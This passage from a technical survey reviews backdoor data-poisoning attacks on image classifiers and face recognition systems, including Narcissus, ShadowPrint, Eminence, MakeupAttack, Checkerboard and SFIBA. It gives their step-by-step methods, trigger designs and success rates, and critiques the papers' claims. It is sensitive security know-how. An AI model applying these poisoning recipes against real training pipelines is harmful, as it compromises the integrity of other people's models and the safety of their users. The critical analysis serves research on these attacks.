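where f′ is the substitute and no value of δ exceeds 16. The images already belong to class t, so the noise makes the substitute more confident of a correct answer. Most adversarial noise pushes images across the boundary between two classes, and the position of that boundary depends on both. Zeng and colleagues argue that their noise points towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mainly on the images the attacker already has.

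The attack has five steps:

1. Train the substitute on public images that suit the task but share no classes with the victim's data.
2. Fine-tune it on the target-class images for five passes.
3. Optimise δ for 1,000 steps.
4. Add δ to a few target-class images and submit them with their correct labels.
5. Once the victim has trained the model, add a stronger version of the noise, such as 3δ, to any image that the model should misclassify.

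The table compares Narcissus with Sleeper Agent at the same poisoning rates, in tests that Zeng and colleagues ran. PubFig contains photographs of 83 public figures, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Victim's data | Public data for Narcissus | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 97.4% | 6.0% |
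| PubFig | CelebA (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256 (objects) | 50 of 100,000 | 85.8% | 4.0% |

Narcissus achieved these rates on images from every other class, while the Sleeper Agent figures cover only one source class. Sleeper Agent also had training data from all classes, but the poisoning rates put it at a disadvantage. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, success fell from 85.3% with 500 poisoned images to 24.7% with 50, and in this comparison it had 25 poisoned images.

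The poisoned images seem to be essential, because noise of this kind had an attack success rate of only 0.44% on the clean CIFAR-10 model in the same comparison.

Fine-tuning the substitute on the target class helps but is not necessary. When Zeng and colleagues skipped it on CIFAR-10 and used a substitute trained only on public images, attack success was still 85.9%. The substitute and the victim were both ResNet-18 in all these comparisons, so the results show that the attack works when the training data differ but do not test different architectures. Zeng and colleagues say that the trigger also works when the architectures differ.

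### Five poisoned images

Two more recent attacks poison as little as 0.01% of the training set, which is five images for CIFAR-10. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poison in the Well*, call their method ShadowPrint and claim attack success of up to 100% at poisoning rates of 0.01% to 0.05%. The trigger blends a pattern φ into the whole image:

T(x) = (1 − w)x + wφ,

where w sets the pattern's strength. The attacker optimises φ on a substitute so that the feature vectors of all triggered images point in the same direction, whatever the images show. The objective is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors. (The paper describes minimising it, which would spread the vectors apart, so the printed formula probably lacks a minus sign.) The target class plays no part in this calculation. The attacker assigns it afterwards, either by adding triggered images with false labels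 or by adding the trigger to images that already belong to the class.

A handful of poisoned images could be enough because, if the trigger gives every image nearly the same features, the victim's network only has to learn the label of one small region of its feature space. But even a clean network would then tend to put all triggered images in one class, which could happen to be the target. Feng and colleagues do not report how often a clean model assigns images with the ShadowPrint trigger to the target class, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success comes from poisoning.

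The researchers define three attackers, none of whom has access to the victim's weights. The "white-box" attacker knows the victim's architecture and has part of its training data, the "black-box" attacker has only part of the data, and the "data-free" attacker has neither. In dirty-label tests on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, attack success was 99.9% with a ResNet-34 substitute and a ResNet-18 victim. For the data-free attacker, they trained a ResNet-34 substitute on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 91.3% against ResNet-18 and 85.9% against VGG13, although the table of these results gives no poisoning rate. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs, so this is a mild test of whether the attack works with unfamiliar data.

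Knowing the architecture also gave no clear advantage in tests with a fainter trigger, where success rates were far enough below 100% for one to show. At strength w = 0.1, attack success on CIFAR-10 ranged from 20.0% to 56.8% across nine combinations of substitute and victim. It averaged 37% when the architectures matched and 39% when they differed. At w = 0.2, every combination reached at least 99.1%. At that strength, a pattern that uses the full brightness range can change a pixel by up to 51 levels, compared with 16 for the poisoned images of Sleeper Agent and Narcissus. Some of ShadowPrint's success may therefore come from a stronger signal in the training data.

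### Eminence in three settings

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents Eminence, an attack closely related to ShadowPrint and developed by several of the same researchers. Its trigger also blends into images, and the attacker again optimises it to bring the features of triggered images together, this time by reducing the distances between them. The researchers ran the same attack with different amounts of knowledge about the victim, which helps show how far it depends on that knowledge.

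The following table summarises attack success at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Each cell gives the average and range of six published results, from three architectures each tested with dirty and clean labels. The convolutional victim models are ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG13. The others are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

| Victim's data | Victims | "White-box" | "Gray-box" | "Black-box" |
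|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 97.9% (94.3–99.9) | 99.3% (96.2–100) | 99.8% (99.0–100) |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 99.8% (99.3–100) | 99.8% (99.4–100) | 99.9% (99.8–100) |
| Tiny ImageNet | Convolutional | 99.6% (98.9–99.9) | 99.9% (99.8–100) | 100% (all six) |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformers | 97.5% (93.8–99.9) | 93.0% (90.2–97.4) | 91.7% (88.1–96.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformers | 99.9% (99.4–100) | 93.6% (90.3–96.7) | 92.7% (87.4–96.3) |
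| Tiny ImageNet | Transformers | 100% (99.9–100) | 97.3% (93.8–99.8) | 95.6% (90.7–99.6) |

For convolutional victims, extra knowledge did not help the attacker, and the "white-box" averages were slightly lower. For transformers, knowing the architecture added about 3 to 6 percentage points. In the other two settings, the attacker used a ResNet-34 substitute, which processes images quite differently from a transformer.

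All three of the experiment's labels need careful reading. The "white-box" attacker knows the victim's architecture and has data from the same distribution but does not read the victim's weights, so the experiment does not measure the value of white-box access as defined here. The "gray-box" attacker has similar data and knows the task, but uses a different architecture.

Feng and colleagues describe the Eminence "black-box" setting in two ways. In their threat model, the attacker has no direct knowledge of the victim's task, model or data and relies on public substitutes and synthetic data. When describing the experiments, they use the term to mean that the attacker and the victim use different architectures, which is also true of the "gray-box" setting. They do not name a dataset for the "black-box" substitute, so the last column could represent an attacker whose data is unrelated to the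 victim's or much like it.

The attacker must know something about the task. A dirty-label attacker has to supply a label that the victim uses, and a clean-label attacker needs images of the target class. Both must also get their images into the victim's training set.

Feng and colleagues also claim that Eminence lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.5%, but on Tiny ImageNet the convolutional victims lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attacker poisons ten of that dataset's 100,000 images. Narcissus poisoned 50 and changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. ShadowPrint shows a similar loss to Eminence, about five points for ResNet-18, whether the attacker poisoned ten images or 50. Perhaps the clean and poisoned models had different training settings, in which case the accuracy figures don't measure the effect of the poison.

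The researchers also argue that so few images are enough because the trigger moves features into a sparsely populated region between classes, where a few labels can shift the boundary. According to their theory, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images. The proof assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, and that each poisoned image acts independently and on average shifts the boundary in the attacker's favour. Deep networks violate the assumption about the loss, and the assumption about the shift presupposes much of the conclusion. The theory also predicts a drop in clean accuracy proportional to the poisoning rate, which fits poorly with a drop of several points from ten images.

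### Why poisons transfer or fail

The attacks that hide the patch depend most on the substitute. Their poisoned images change how the victim model responds to the patch only through features or gradients, which differ between networks. Feature collision works when the victim keeps the attacker's feature extractor, but not when the victim trains a new one. Gradient matching still works when the victim trains from a new random initialization, especially if the attacker retrains the substitute, but it is much less effective when the victim uses a different architecture.

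Narcissus, ShadowPrint and Eminence place the trigger in the poisoned images, so the victim model can learn to associate it with the target class during its own training. The substitute only has to produce a pattern that another network can also learn easily. The victim may represent that pattern quite differently from the substitute, as long as it can distinguish the pattern from ordinary image content. This makes the attack somewhat less secret, because the training set contains the trigger and a defender may be able to recover it.

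Similar data probably makes transfer easier, since networks trained on similar images tend to learn similar textures and shapes. In two of these attacks, having relevant data seems to matter more than knowing the architecture, though the comparisons are rough. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the target class added 11 points to Narcissus, and ShadowPrint lost 9 to 14 points without the victim's data. Changing the architecture made little difference to ShadowPrint, but it mattered much more for Sleeper Agent, which had all the data in every test.

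### What the attacker pays instead

Each attack replaces access to the victim's model with some combination of data, computation and poisoned images.

| Attack | Data for the substitute | Main computation | Training data altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger | None if the victim's pretrained extractor is public, but images of the source and target classes for the poison | Optimise each set of poisoned images | 5.9% in the two-class tests |
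| Sleeper Agent | The victim's training set | Train and repeatedly retrain one or more substitutes | 1% on CIFAR-10, 0.05% on ImageNet |
| Narcissus | Public images and examples of the target class | Train one substitute, then optimise one pattern | 0.024% to 0.05% |
| ShadowPrint and Eminence | Part of the victim's data or a related dataset | Optimise one pattern on a trained substitute | 0.01% to 0.05% |

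Feature collision takes little computation once the attacker has the extractor. Saha and colleagues made 100 poisoned images in about five minutes on a single graphics card. Sleeper Agent needs much more computation. With four rounds of retraining, one substitute needs five training runs and an ensemble of four needs 20. When the victim and substitutes were all ResNet-18 models, using four retrained substitutes instead of one raised attack success only from 85.3% to 88.5%. Four substitutes without retraining achieved 74.8%, so retraining one substitute worked better with a similar amount of computation.

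A Narcissus attacker who has trained a substitute on public images can reuse it for new target classes, repeating only the brief fine-tuning and the search for a pattern. For Eminence, most of the effort may go into collecting data. When the trigger was designed with a sample equal to 5% of the victim's training set, attack success was 89.9% to 92.5%, and with 15% to 20% it was at least 99.5%. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, 500 times as many as the attacker would need to plant the trigger.

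## An attack on face recognition by queries and poisoning

Unlike the attacks built on substitutes, *MakeupAttack* queries the victim's own model. Sun, Jing and colleagues presented it in 2024 as a feature-space attack that needs only poisoned data and queries to that model, whereas DFST and DEFEAT assume full access. The attacker trains a network that adds makeup to photographs of faces, labels the altered faces with the target person's name, and refines the makeup using the victim's partly trained model. After training, the victim's model should recognise any face with this makeup as the target person.

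### A generator that copies makeup

The generator G takes two photographs, a source face s and a reference face r with makeup. Its output G(s, r) should show the person in s with the makeup from r. The style therefore comes from the reference photograph, whereas DFST's generator gives every image the same sunset style. Sun and colleagues adapted an existing makeup-transfer network, PSGAN, and trained it on 2,719 faces with makeup and 1,115 without.

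G is trained with several losses. Two discriminators, one for faces with makeup and one for faces without, push G towards realistic pictures. A makeup loss compares G(s, r) with a rough guide made by histogram matching. The training program makes this guide by recolouring the lips in s so that the darkest pixel takes the darkest value found in the lips of r, the next darkest takes the next value, and so on. It does the same for the skin and the eye shadow. Another loss discourages changes when a face serves as its own reference.

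As in DFST, there is also a cycle-consistency loss, which requires the original face to be recoverable. Sun and colleagues suspected that a generator that also has to produce a trigger would make faces that differ slightly from ordinary made-up ones, and that G alone could not undo this. They therefore added a correction network R and minimised

‖R(G(R(G(s, r)), s)) − s‖₁,

together with the same expression with s and r exchanged. Reading from the inside, G gives s the makeup from r, R corrects the result, G restores the bare look of s, and R corrects it again. The attacker uses R only to train G, and makes the poisoned images with G alone.

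This stage doesn't involve a face recognition model, so it needs no access to the victim.

### Choosing among sixteen reference faces

If every poisoned face wore the same makeup, the faces might form a tight group in the victim's feature space, where a detector could find them. The attacker therefore keeps 16 reference faces with different styles and picks one for each face to be poisoned. The choice depends on mutual information, a measure of how well the pixel values of one image predict those at the same positions in another:

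I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B).

Here H(A) is the entropy of image A, which is high when its pixel values are hard to predict, and H(A, B) is the entropy of the pairs of pixel values at matching positions in A and B. Normalised mutual information divides the mutual information by a measure of the images' entropies, typically to give a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose image A has four pixels: dark, dark, light, light. Image B, with the pixels light, light, dark, dark, scores 1 against A because each value in A determines the value in B. Image C, with the pixels dark, light, dark, light, scores 0 because the values in A don't help predict those in C. The score therefore depends on whether two images share a layout, even if their brightness differs. This suits photographs taken in different lighting, and the calculation requires no neural network.

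The choice of measure made a noticeable difference on PubFig. With a ResNet-50 victim and no guidance from the victim's model, choosing references by mutual information gave an attack success rate of 97.31% and a clean accuracy of 85.24%. Choosing them at random gave 96.29% and 82.72%, and choosing them by structural similarity gave 92.63% and 81.57%.

At test time, the attacker uses only the reference that this procedure chose most often during training. Sun and colleagues explain that a single style is easier for the model to recognise. The variety of references in training therefore helps to hide the poisoned images, but protects less against a detector that examines faces submitted to the finished system. Sun and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual feature vectors, on poisoned training images.

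### The training loop

The attack runs alongside the victim's training:

1. The attacker trains G on the makeup collection.
2. The attacker applies G to 10% of the victim's training images, replaces the originals with the results and gives them the target person's label.
3. The victim's model trains on this dataset for 150 passes with the ordinary classification loss.
4. The attacker fine-tunes G with the help of the partly trained model.
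5. The attacker makes the poisoned images again with the new G and replaces the old ones.
6. The victim's model trains for another 150 passes.

The fine-tuning in step 4 adds a loss based on the average of

1 − cos[M(x_g), M(G(s, r) + ψ)],

where M is the feature extractor of the victim's model, x_g is a clean photograph of the target person and ψ is random noise. The loss is small when the made-up face and the genuine photograph have feature vectors that point in the same direction. Sun and colleagues used three clean photographs as guides, and added the noise so that the effect would not depend on exact pixel values. A matching term exchanges s and r, and R has a loss of its own that also uses M.

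In a latent backdoor attack, the attacker also moves triggered inputs towards the features of a target person, but does so by changing both the trigger and the model's weights. In this attack, the attacker changes only the generator, and the victim changes the model through ordinary training.

### What a 10% poisoning rate means

Sun and colleagues selected 62 people from PubFig, with 72 photographs each (4,464 in total). From VGGFace2, a larger face dataset, they selected 270 people with 500 photographs each (135,000 in total). Ten per cent of these totals would be about 446 and 13,500 images.

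The true numbers are probably slightly lower, because the researchers must have kept some photographs for testing. They don't state how many, but the PubFig results strongly suggest 434, or seven for each of the 62 people. Of the 45 results for individual networks that are below 100%, 39 correspond to a whole number of images out of 434. That would leave 4,030 photographs for training, of which about 403 were poisoned.

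All of these poisoned images are labeled with the name of one person, who has only about 65 genuine photographs in the training set. About six out of seven images under that name would therefore show somebody else wearing makeup. On VGGFace2, poisoned images would outnumber the target's genuine ones by about 27 to one. Anyone who counted the images under each name would notice the anomaly without opening a file, although Sun and colleagues list a low poisoning rate among the goals of a stealthy attack.

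Other attacks on face recognition have needed far fewer images. Narcissus used three poisoned photographs in a different subset of PubFig. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), 500 images with a blended trigger gave an average success rate of 99.19% on a dataset of 1,595 people. Sun and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% in all their attack experiments, so their results don't show whether a makeup trigger would work at a lower rate.

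### Comparison with poison-only attacks

The table gives averages over three networks, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

| Attack | PubFig: attack success | PubFig: clean accuracy | VGGFace2: attack success | VGGFace2: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.02% | – | 98.71% |
| BadNets (white square) | 100% | 87.02% | 99.56% | 98.34% |
| Blend (faint noise over the image) | 100% | 87.48% | 100% | 98.43% |
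| SIG (wave pattern) | 11.06% | 85.76% | 49.04% | 98.30% |
| ReFool (reflections) | 24.99% | 85.40% | 68.08% | 98.27% |
| WaNet (warping) | 23.58% | 80.72% | 99.88% | 98.34% |
| ISSBA (hidden message) | 58.06% | 69.20% | 100% | 76.89% |
| MakeupAttack | 96.03% | 89.39% | 99.83% | 98.35% |

Without any access to the model, BadNets and Blend succeeded more often than MakeupAttack on PubFig. Makeup's advantage is that it is harder to see than their triggers. Among the less conspicuous triggers, makeup was the only one that worked reliably on both datasets.

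WaNet's results show how much the dataset matters. Its attack success rose from 23.58% on PubFig to 99.88% on VGGFace2, slightly above that of MakeupAttack. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure on PubFig to a lack of training samples. This is plausible, since VGGFace2 supplied about seven times as many photographs per person and about 30 times as many poisoned images. A slight warp is a weak signal, and the network may need many examples to learn it. The result therefore shows that WaNet struggles with small face datasets, not with faces in general.

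The comparison with SIG and ReFool is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues describe both as clean-label attacks and give a poisoning rate of 10% for every attack. But a clean-label attacker can alter only images of the target person, who accounts for 1.6% of the PubFig selection and 0.4% of the VGGFace2 selection, so poisoning all of them would still fall far short of 10%. Either the rate means something else for these attacks, such as 10% of the target class, or the poisoned images did not keep their correct labels. If it means 10% of the target class, SIG and ReFool each had only six or seven poisoned PubFig images, while MakeupAttack had about 400.

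Sun and colleagues also excluded attacks that rely on control of training, to make the comparison fair. This leaves out DFST and DEFEAT, the two attacks whose need for access they criticise, so the experiment does not measure how much training control would help on the same faces. They say they followed WaNet's original settings, but they do not say whether these included the randomly altered warps that its developers added during training.

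### Whether queries are enough

The guiding loss contains M, the feature extractor of the victim's model, so the attacker must at least be able to observe or compare feature vectors. A system that identifies people might return only a name and a score. Some systems instead verify whether two photographs show the same person, a distinction explained in *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025). If such a system reported the cosine similarity between the two faces, the attacker could submit a made-up face with a genuine photograph of the target and read off the value of the loss.

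The attacker also needs a gradient through M to improve the generator, but neither *MakeupAttack* nor its appendix describes how to estimate one or gives a number of queries. *GenAttack* (2018) reports that ZOO's method takes two queries per pixel value. At that rate, one full estimate for each of the 1,115 faces without makeup would take about 336 million queries. An attacker could use fewer queries by making rougher estimates, but would then have to show that the fine-tuning still worked.

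The description fits ordinary gradient computation better. According to the method overview, adversaries "retrieve the currently saved optimal target model" before fine-tuning the generator. A saved copy of the model would give them white-box access.

The attack's timing is also a problem for Sun and colleagues' claim that their threat model suits third-party platforms and APIs. An API normally gives access to a finished model, but this attacker has to reach the model halfway through its training and then replace about 400 files in a dataset that the training program is still using. Someone who only contributes photographs to a dataset doesn't have that access.

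The claim of limited access is partly justified, because the victim's model trains with the ordinary loss and the attacker never sets its weights or adds a penalty. The attacker therefore has less power than the DFST attacker. Sun and colleagues say the work on the generator runs in the background without interrupting the victim's training. An insider at a cloud platform who could read saved models and write to the data store would have enough access. Wahida and colleagues, who use MakeupAttack as their example of a subtle backdoor, assume an attacker with write access to the training data pipeline and call this "gray-box". Unlike MakeupAttack, however, their attack does not change the labels.

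An attacker could avoid these requirements by running the whole loop on a substitute model and submitting only the final images. The attack would be poison-only, and its success would depend on whether makeup refined for one network also works on another. Sun and colleagues built two poisoned datasets with their method and released them to other researchers. Training different networks from scratch on these datasets would test whether the makeup transfers, but they report no such experiment.

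*Diversity Matters* (2026) assumes a stricter threat model. Its attacker has the clean training set and a public pretrained encoder but knows nothing about the victim's architecture, weights or training procedure. The attacker uses the encoder only to choose which images to poison. A public face recognition network could similarly supply M in MakeupAttack.

### What guidance from the target adds

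Sun and colleagues also tested a version without guidance, in which the generator and the poisoned images stay the same throughout training. This version needs no queries, gradients or substitute model.

| Dataset and network | Clean model's accuracy | Attack success, unguided | Attack success, guided | Clean accuracy, unguided | Clean accuracy, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, Inception-v3 | 92.40% | 97.00% | 97.47% | 90.32% | 92.17% |
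| PubFig, ResNet-50 | 89.17% | 97.31% | 98.16% | 85.24% | 90.74% |
| PubFig, VGG-16 | 85.48% | 91.94% | 92.47% | 79.72% | 85.25% |
| VGGFace2, Inception-v3 | 98.45% | 99.56% | 99.70% | 97.34% | 97.66% |
| VGGFace2, ResNet-50 | 98.52% | 99.70% | 99.89% | 98.12% | 98.47% |
| VGGFace2, VGG-16 | 99.16% | 99.75% | 99.90% | 98.81% | 98.94% |

On PubFig, the unguided attack succeeded 95.41% of the time on average and the guided one 96.03%. On VGGFace2, the averages were 99.67% and 99.83%. If the PubFig test set did contain 434 images, guidance changed the outcome for only two to four of them on each network. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on attack success as significant.

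For a ResNet-50 victim on PubFig, guidance raised attack success by 0.85 percentage points. Adding the correction network R had already raised it by 1.23 points, and choosing references by mutual information instead of structural similarity raised it by 4.68 points. Neither the correction network nor the choice of references requires access to the victim's model.

The effect on clean accuracy is larger. Without guidance, average accuracy on PubFig was 85.09%, almost four points below that of a clean model. With guidance it was 89.39%, slightly above the clean model. Sun and colleagues report an improvement of 0.13 to 1.85 points in the text, but their table shows gains of 5.50 points for ResNet-50 and 5.53 for VGG-16. The averages in the table agree with these larger gains, so the mistake is probably in the text. The largest loss of clean accuracy also differs, at 0.82 points in the text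 and 0.79 in the table, so the text may describe an earlier set of results.

It is uncertain, though, whether access to the target caused this gain, because besides using the target's features, the guided version also trains the generator for longer than the unguided one and supplies new poisoned images halfway through. A fairer test would also include a generator trained for the same extra time without the target's features, and another that uses features from a substitute model.

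The learning rate falls by a factor of ten every 50 passes, so it should be a thousandth of its initial value by the time the attacker replaces the images. The weights would then change very little, which makes a gain of more than five points surprising. Perhaps the schedule restarted when training resumed. If so, part of the gain could come from the restart, unless the unguided models had one too.

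Fine-tuning the generator may also make the poisoned images harder for a human reviewer to notice, although there would still be a surplus of pictures under one name. The only evidence is a set of sample pictures in the appendix, in which the fine-tuned generator produces less obvious makeup than the original generator and leaves faces closer to the original photographs.

Access to the target therefore did almost nothing to help the attacker create a working backdoor. It may help preserve clean accuracy when the dataset is small. An unguided VGG-16 model on PubFig lost 5.76 points of clean accuracy, enough for a careful owner to investigate, while no model on VGGFace2 lost more than 1.11 points, even without guidance.

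### Later attacks without gradients

Researchers have since tried methods that don't need a gradient from the victim's model. In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters candidate triggers and keeps those that best balance attack success and concealment. The triggers change an image's low frequencies, its broad, gradual variations, which survive compression better than fine detail. Liu and colleagues report attack success of at least 99%. They evaluate the candidates on their own substitute model and never query the victim's, so this is a poison-only attack with a substitute. They also classify WaNet as a black-box attack, whereas the GRASP paper labels it white-box.

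Backdoor-as-a-Service, which *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes as a fully black-box backdoor attack, relies on real queries to a deployed model. The attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. They use a genetic algorithm to search for changes in brightness, colour, frequency or geometry that make the model's outputs differ between two chosen groups of images. A separate program then applies the changes and reinterprets the outputs. Cerreta and Costa used this method to make a digit classifier recognise letters and a filter for sexual content classify demographic groups.

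This attack exploits patterns that the classifier had already learned. It plants nothing in the model, which behaves exactly as before for everyone else. The attack is closer to adversarial reprogramming than to a usual backdoor, so it doesn't show that queries can replace gradients when an attacker designs poisoned data.

*XSub* (2024) comes closer to combining the two kinds of access. In its basic form, the attacker substitutes some of an input's features to fool a trained black-box classifier. In the backdoor version, the attacker also submits poisoned data to a service that regularly retrains on user contributions, and the substitution serves as the trigger. The attacker would then not need to read a saved copy of the model or replace files during training.

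## Poisoning with triggers that need no trained attack model

Early attacks such as BadNets needed no trained attack model, but they relied on false labels. Fixed patterns do much worse when the labels stay correct and the attacker alters only a few images. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *Checkerboard* (2026) that SIG, which adds the same wave pattern to images of the target class, had an attack success rate of only 0.36% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images. But their own fixed pattern reached 95.72% with the same number of images and the same limit on pixel changes.

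### A trigger from the statistics of neighbouring pixels

The trigger adds one pattern δ to every image at strength α, so that T(x) = x + αδ, with each value of δ between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues compare patterns by how well a linear test could separate triggered images from clean ones. Such a test reduces each image to one number, a weighted sum of its pixel values. The Fisher ratio measures the separation as the squared difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the sum of their variances.

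Adding δ to every image shifts the average by αδ but leaves the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how pixel values vary together, unchanged. With the best choice of weights, the ratio is

(α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is large when δ changes images in a way that natural images seldom vary. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If δ brightens both pixels by 1, then δ = (1, 1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≈ 1.05, because neighbouring pixels often brighten together. If δ brightens one and darkens the other, then δ = (1, −1) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 20.

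This attacker has no images from which to estimate Σ, so Yang and colleagues make two assumptions instead. The pattern g is the same in the red, green and blue channels, and each pixel in a natural image tends to resemble its four neighbours above, below, left and right. The quantity to maximise becomes

λ · (sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over neighbouring pairs) + β · (sum of gᵢ² over pixels),

where λ and β are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4 and no gᵢ² can exceed 1. A checkerboard that alternates between +1 and −1 at every pixel reaches all these limits at once, whatever the values of λ and β. The only other pattern that does so is the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

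The attacker knows the checkerboard trigger before seeing any data. They add it to randomly chosen images of the target class and leave the labels unchanged.

The checkerboard is optimal under these assumptions, but that doesn't mean a network will learn it. The Fisher ratio alone is a poor guide to attack success. When Yang and colleagues estimated Σ from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and searched for the best pattern in full colour, the attack succeeded only 10.23% of the time. Requiring the same pattern in all three channels raised this to 93.48%, even though a restriction cannot raise the maximum ratio. Much of the method's success therefore depends on the colour restriction, which they justify separately by noting that brightness dominates the structure of natural images.

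The ranking also depends on counting only four neighbours. If diagonal neighbours have more than about half the weight of adjacent ones, stripes score higher than the checkerboard. Horizontal and vertical stripes score the same on a square image, but their attack success rates were 58.44% and 84.01%, respectively.

### How strong is the comparison?

Yang and colleagues claim to beat earlier norm-bounded clean-label attacks, which limit how far any pixel value may change. The limit was 10 brightness levels out of 255 on the first three datasets below and 16 on the last. CelebA-8 sorts photographs of faces into eight classes by makeup, smile and open mouth, and IN-100 contains 100 ImageNet classes. All figures are for a ResNet-18 victim model, with the trigger at the same strength in training and testing.

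| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | Checkerboard | Best norm-bounded rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% | 11.42% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100% | 47.82% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% | 57.68% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points compared with an unpoisoned model. The attack needs the poisoned images, because the checkerboard moved at most 5.20% of images into the target class on unpoisoned models. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was enough for an attack success rate of 74.41%.

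On larger photographs, a poisoning rate of 0.4% requires the attacker to alter two-fifths of the target class, so the result is less impressive than the rate suggests. With 460 poisoned images instead of 520, attack success fell to 59.23%. BAAT, a clean-label attack that changes image attributes with a pretrained editor, had a higher success rate on IN-100, at 93.40%. Yang and colleagues leave it out of the norm-bounded comparison because it has no limit on pixel changes.

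The advantage also shrinks when the attacker can poison more images. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and the rival attacks at their published settings, Checkerboard succeeded 100% of the time. But three attacks that optimise their poisoned data exceeded 90%, as did SIG, whose wave pattern also needs no training. The calculation therefore helps mainly when the attacker can poison very few images.

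Some of the scores for Checkerboard's rivals are surprisingly low. Narcissus scored 50.1% in the test with 500 images, but its developers reported 97.4% with only 25 images and a stronger trigger at test time. Sleeper Agent scored 61.3%, compared with the 85.3% its developers reported. An independent comparison would help establish how large Checkerboard's lead is.

The attack more clearly saves computation. Making the poisoned images took less than 0.1 seconds, while most of the attacks that train or optimise something took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds. However, the attack loses some reliability across architectures. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, its success rate was at least 89% on four convolutional networks but only 35.77% on ViT-Small, a vision transformer. Using 100 poisoned images raised the ViT-Small rate to 53.58%.

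A pattern that alternates at every pixel is also fragile under JPEG compression. Compression at quality 85 reduced attack success to 0.64% on CIFAR-10 and 0.16% on IN-100, and it lowered clean accuracy on IN-100 by only 0.4 points. Squares of 2 × 2 pixels survive compression better, but they are harder for the network to learn. With these squares on IN-100, the attacker had to poison half the target class, and success after compression was still only 40.83%, or 85.67% with a trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time.

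### A separate place for every class

Checkerboard sends all triggered images to one class. An attacker who wants to choose any class at test time needs a separate trigger for each, and one trigger must not activate another's class. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by giving each class one colour channel of one small block of the image. On CIFAR-10, the blocks are 8 × 8 pixels with gaps between them, so an image has room for four blocks of three channels each, or 12 triggers. The gaps reduce the risk that blocks overlap when the victim shifts or rotates images during training.

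The attacker changes a block as follows:

1. Apply a Fourier transform to the block and to a trigger picture. This separates the strength of each frequency, its amplitude, from its phase, which determines where the waves line up. The block keeps its own phases, since these carry most of the recognisable shapes.
2. Treat the amplitudes as an image and use a wavelet transform to split them into coarse content and horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Add the trigger picture's diagonal detail, multiplied by a strength K, to the block's.
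3. Split the result into singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns, and singular vectors, which describe those patterns. Keep the new values but restore the block's original vectors.
4. Reverse the transforms, then keep only the horizontal or only the vertical part of the change, alternating between adjacent blocks.
5. Adjust K separately for each image until a standard measure of image quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, lies between 40 and 42 decibels.

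No step involves a neural network. Yin and colleagues give false labels to the poisoned images, which make up 3% of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 2.5% of a 100-class ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-10 that is 1,500 images, or 150 for each target class.

Average attack success over all classes was at least 99.24% on every dataset and network, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.54 points. Marksman, which trains a trigger generator together with the victim's model, achieved between 99.48% and 100%. Giving up the generator and control of training therefore lowered attack success by less than one percentage point on this task. An earlier attack with the same limited access, which uses patches of different strengths for different classes, averaged about 60% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the ImageNet subset.

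Yin and colleagues also give a proof that a trigger moved to another block stops working, but the proof treats the network as a simple kernel regression and assumes as many poisoned images as clean ones. Their experiments are more informative. When they left out the wavelet step and lowered the trigger's strength to preserve image quality, attack success fell to between 21% and 48%, depending on the class.

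The claim that the triggers are invisible needs more caution, because the quality measure averages over the whole image, while the trigger changes only a tiny part of it. On the ImageNet subset, the trigger changes one channel of a 12 × 12 block, which contains one in 1,365 of the image's values. An average score of 40.25 decibels would mean that those values differ from the originals by about 36% of the full brightness range. Someone who looked closely could notice such a spot.

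### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker with a fixed trigger can also gain by choosing carefully which images carry it. In early selection methods, the attacker planted a backdoor in their own model, recorded which poisoned images had the most influence, and repeated the process. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* that the chosen images lost some of their advantage when the victim's training settings differed from the attacker's. They proposed a way to select images without a trial attack.

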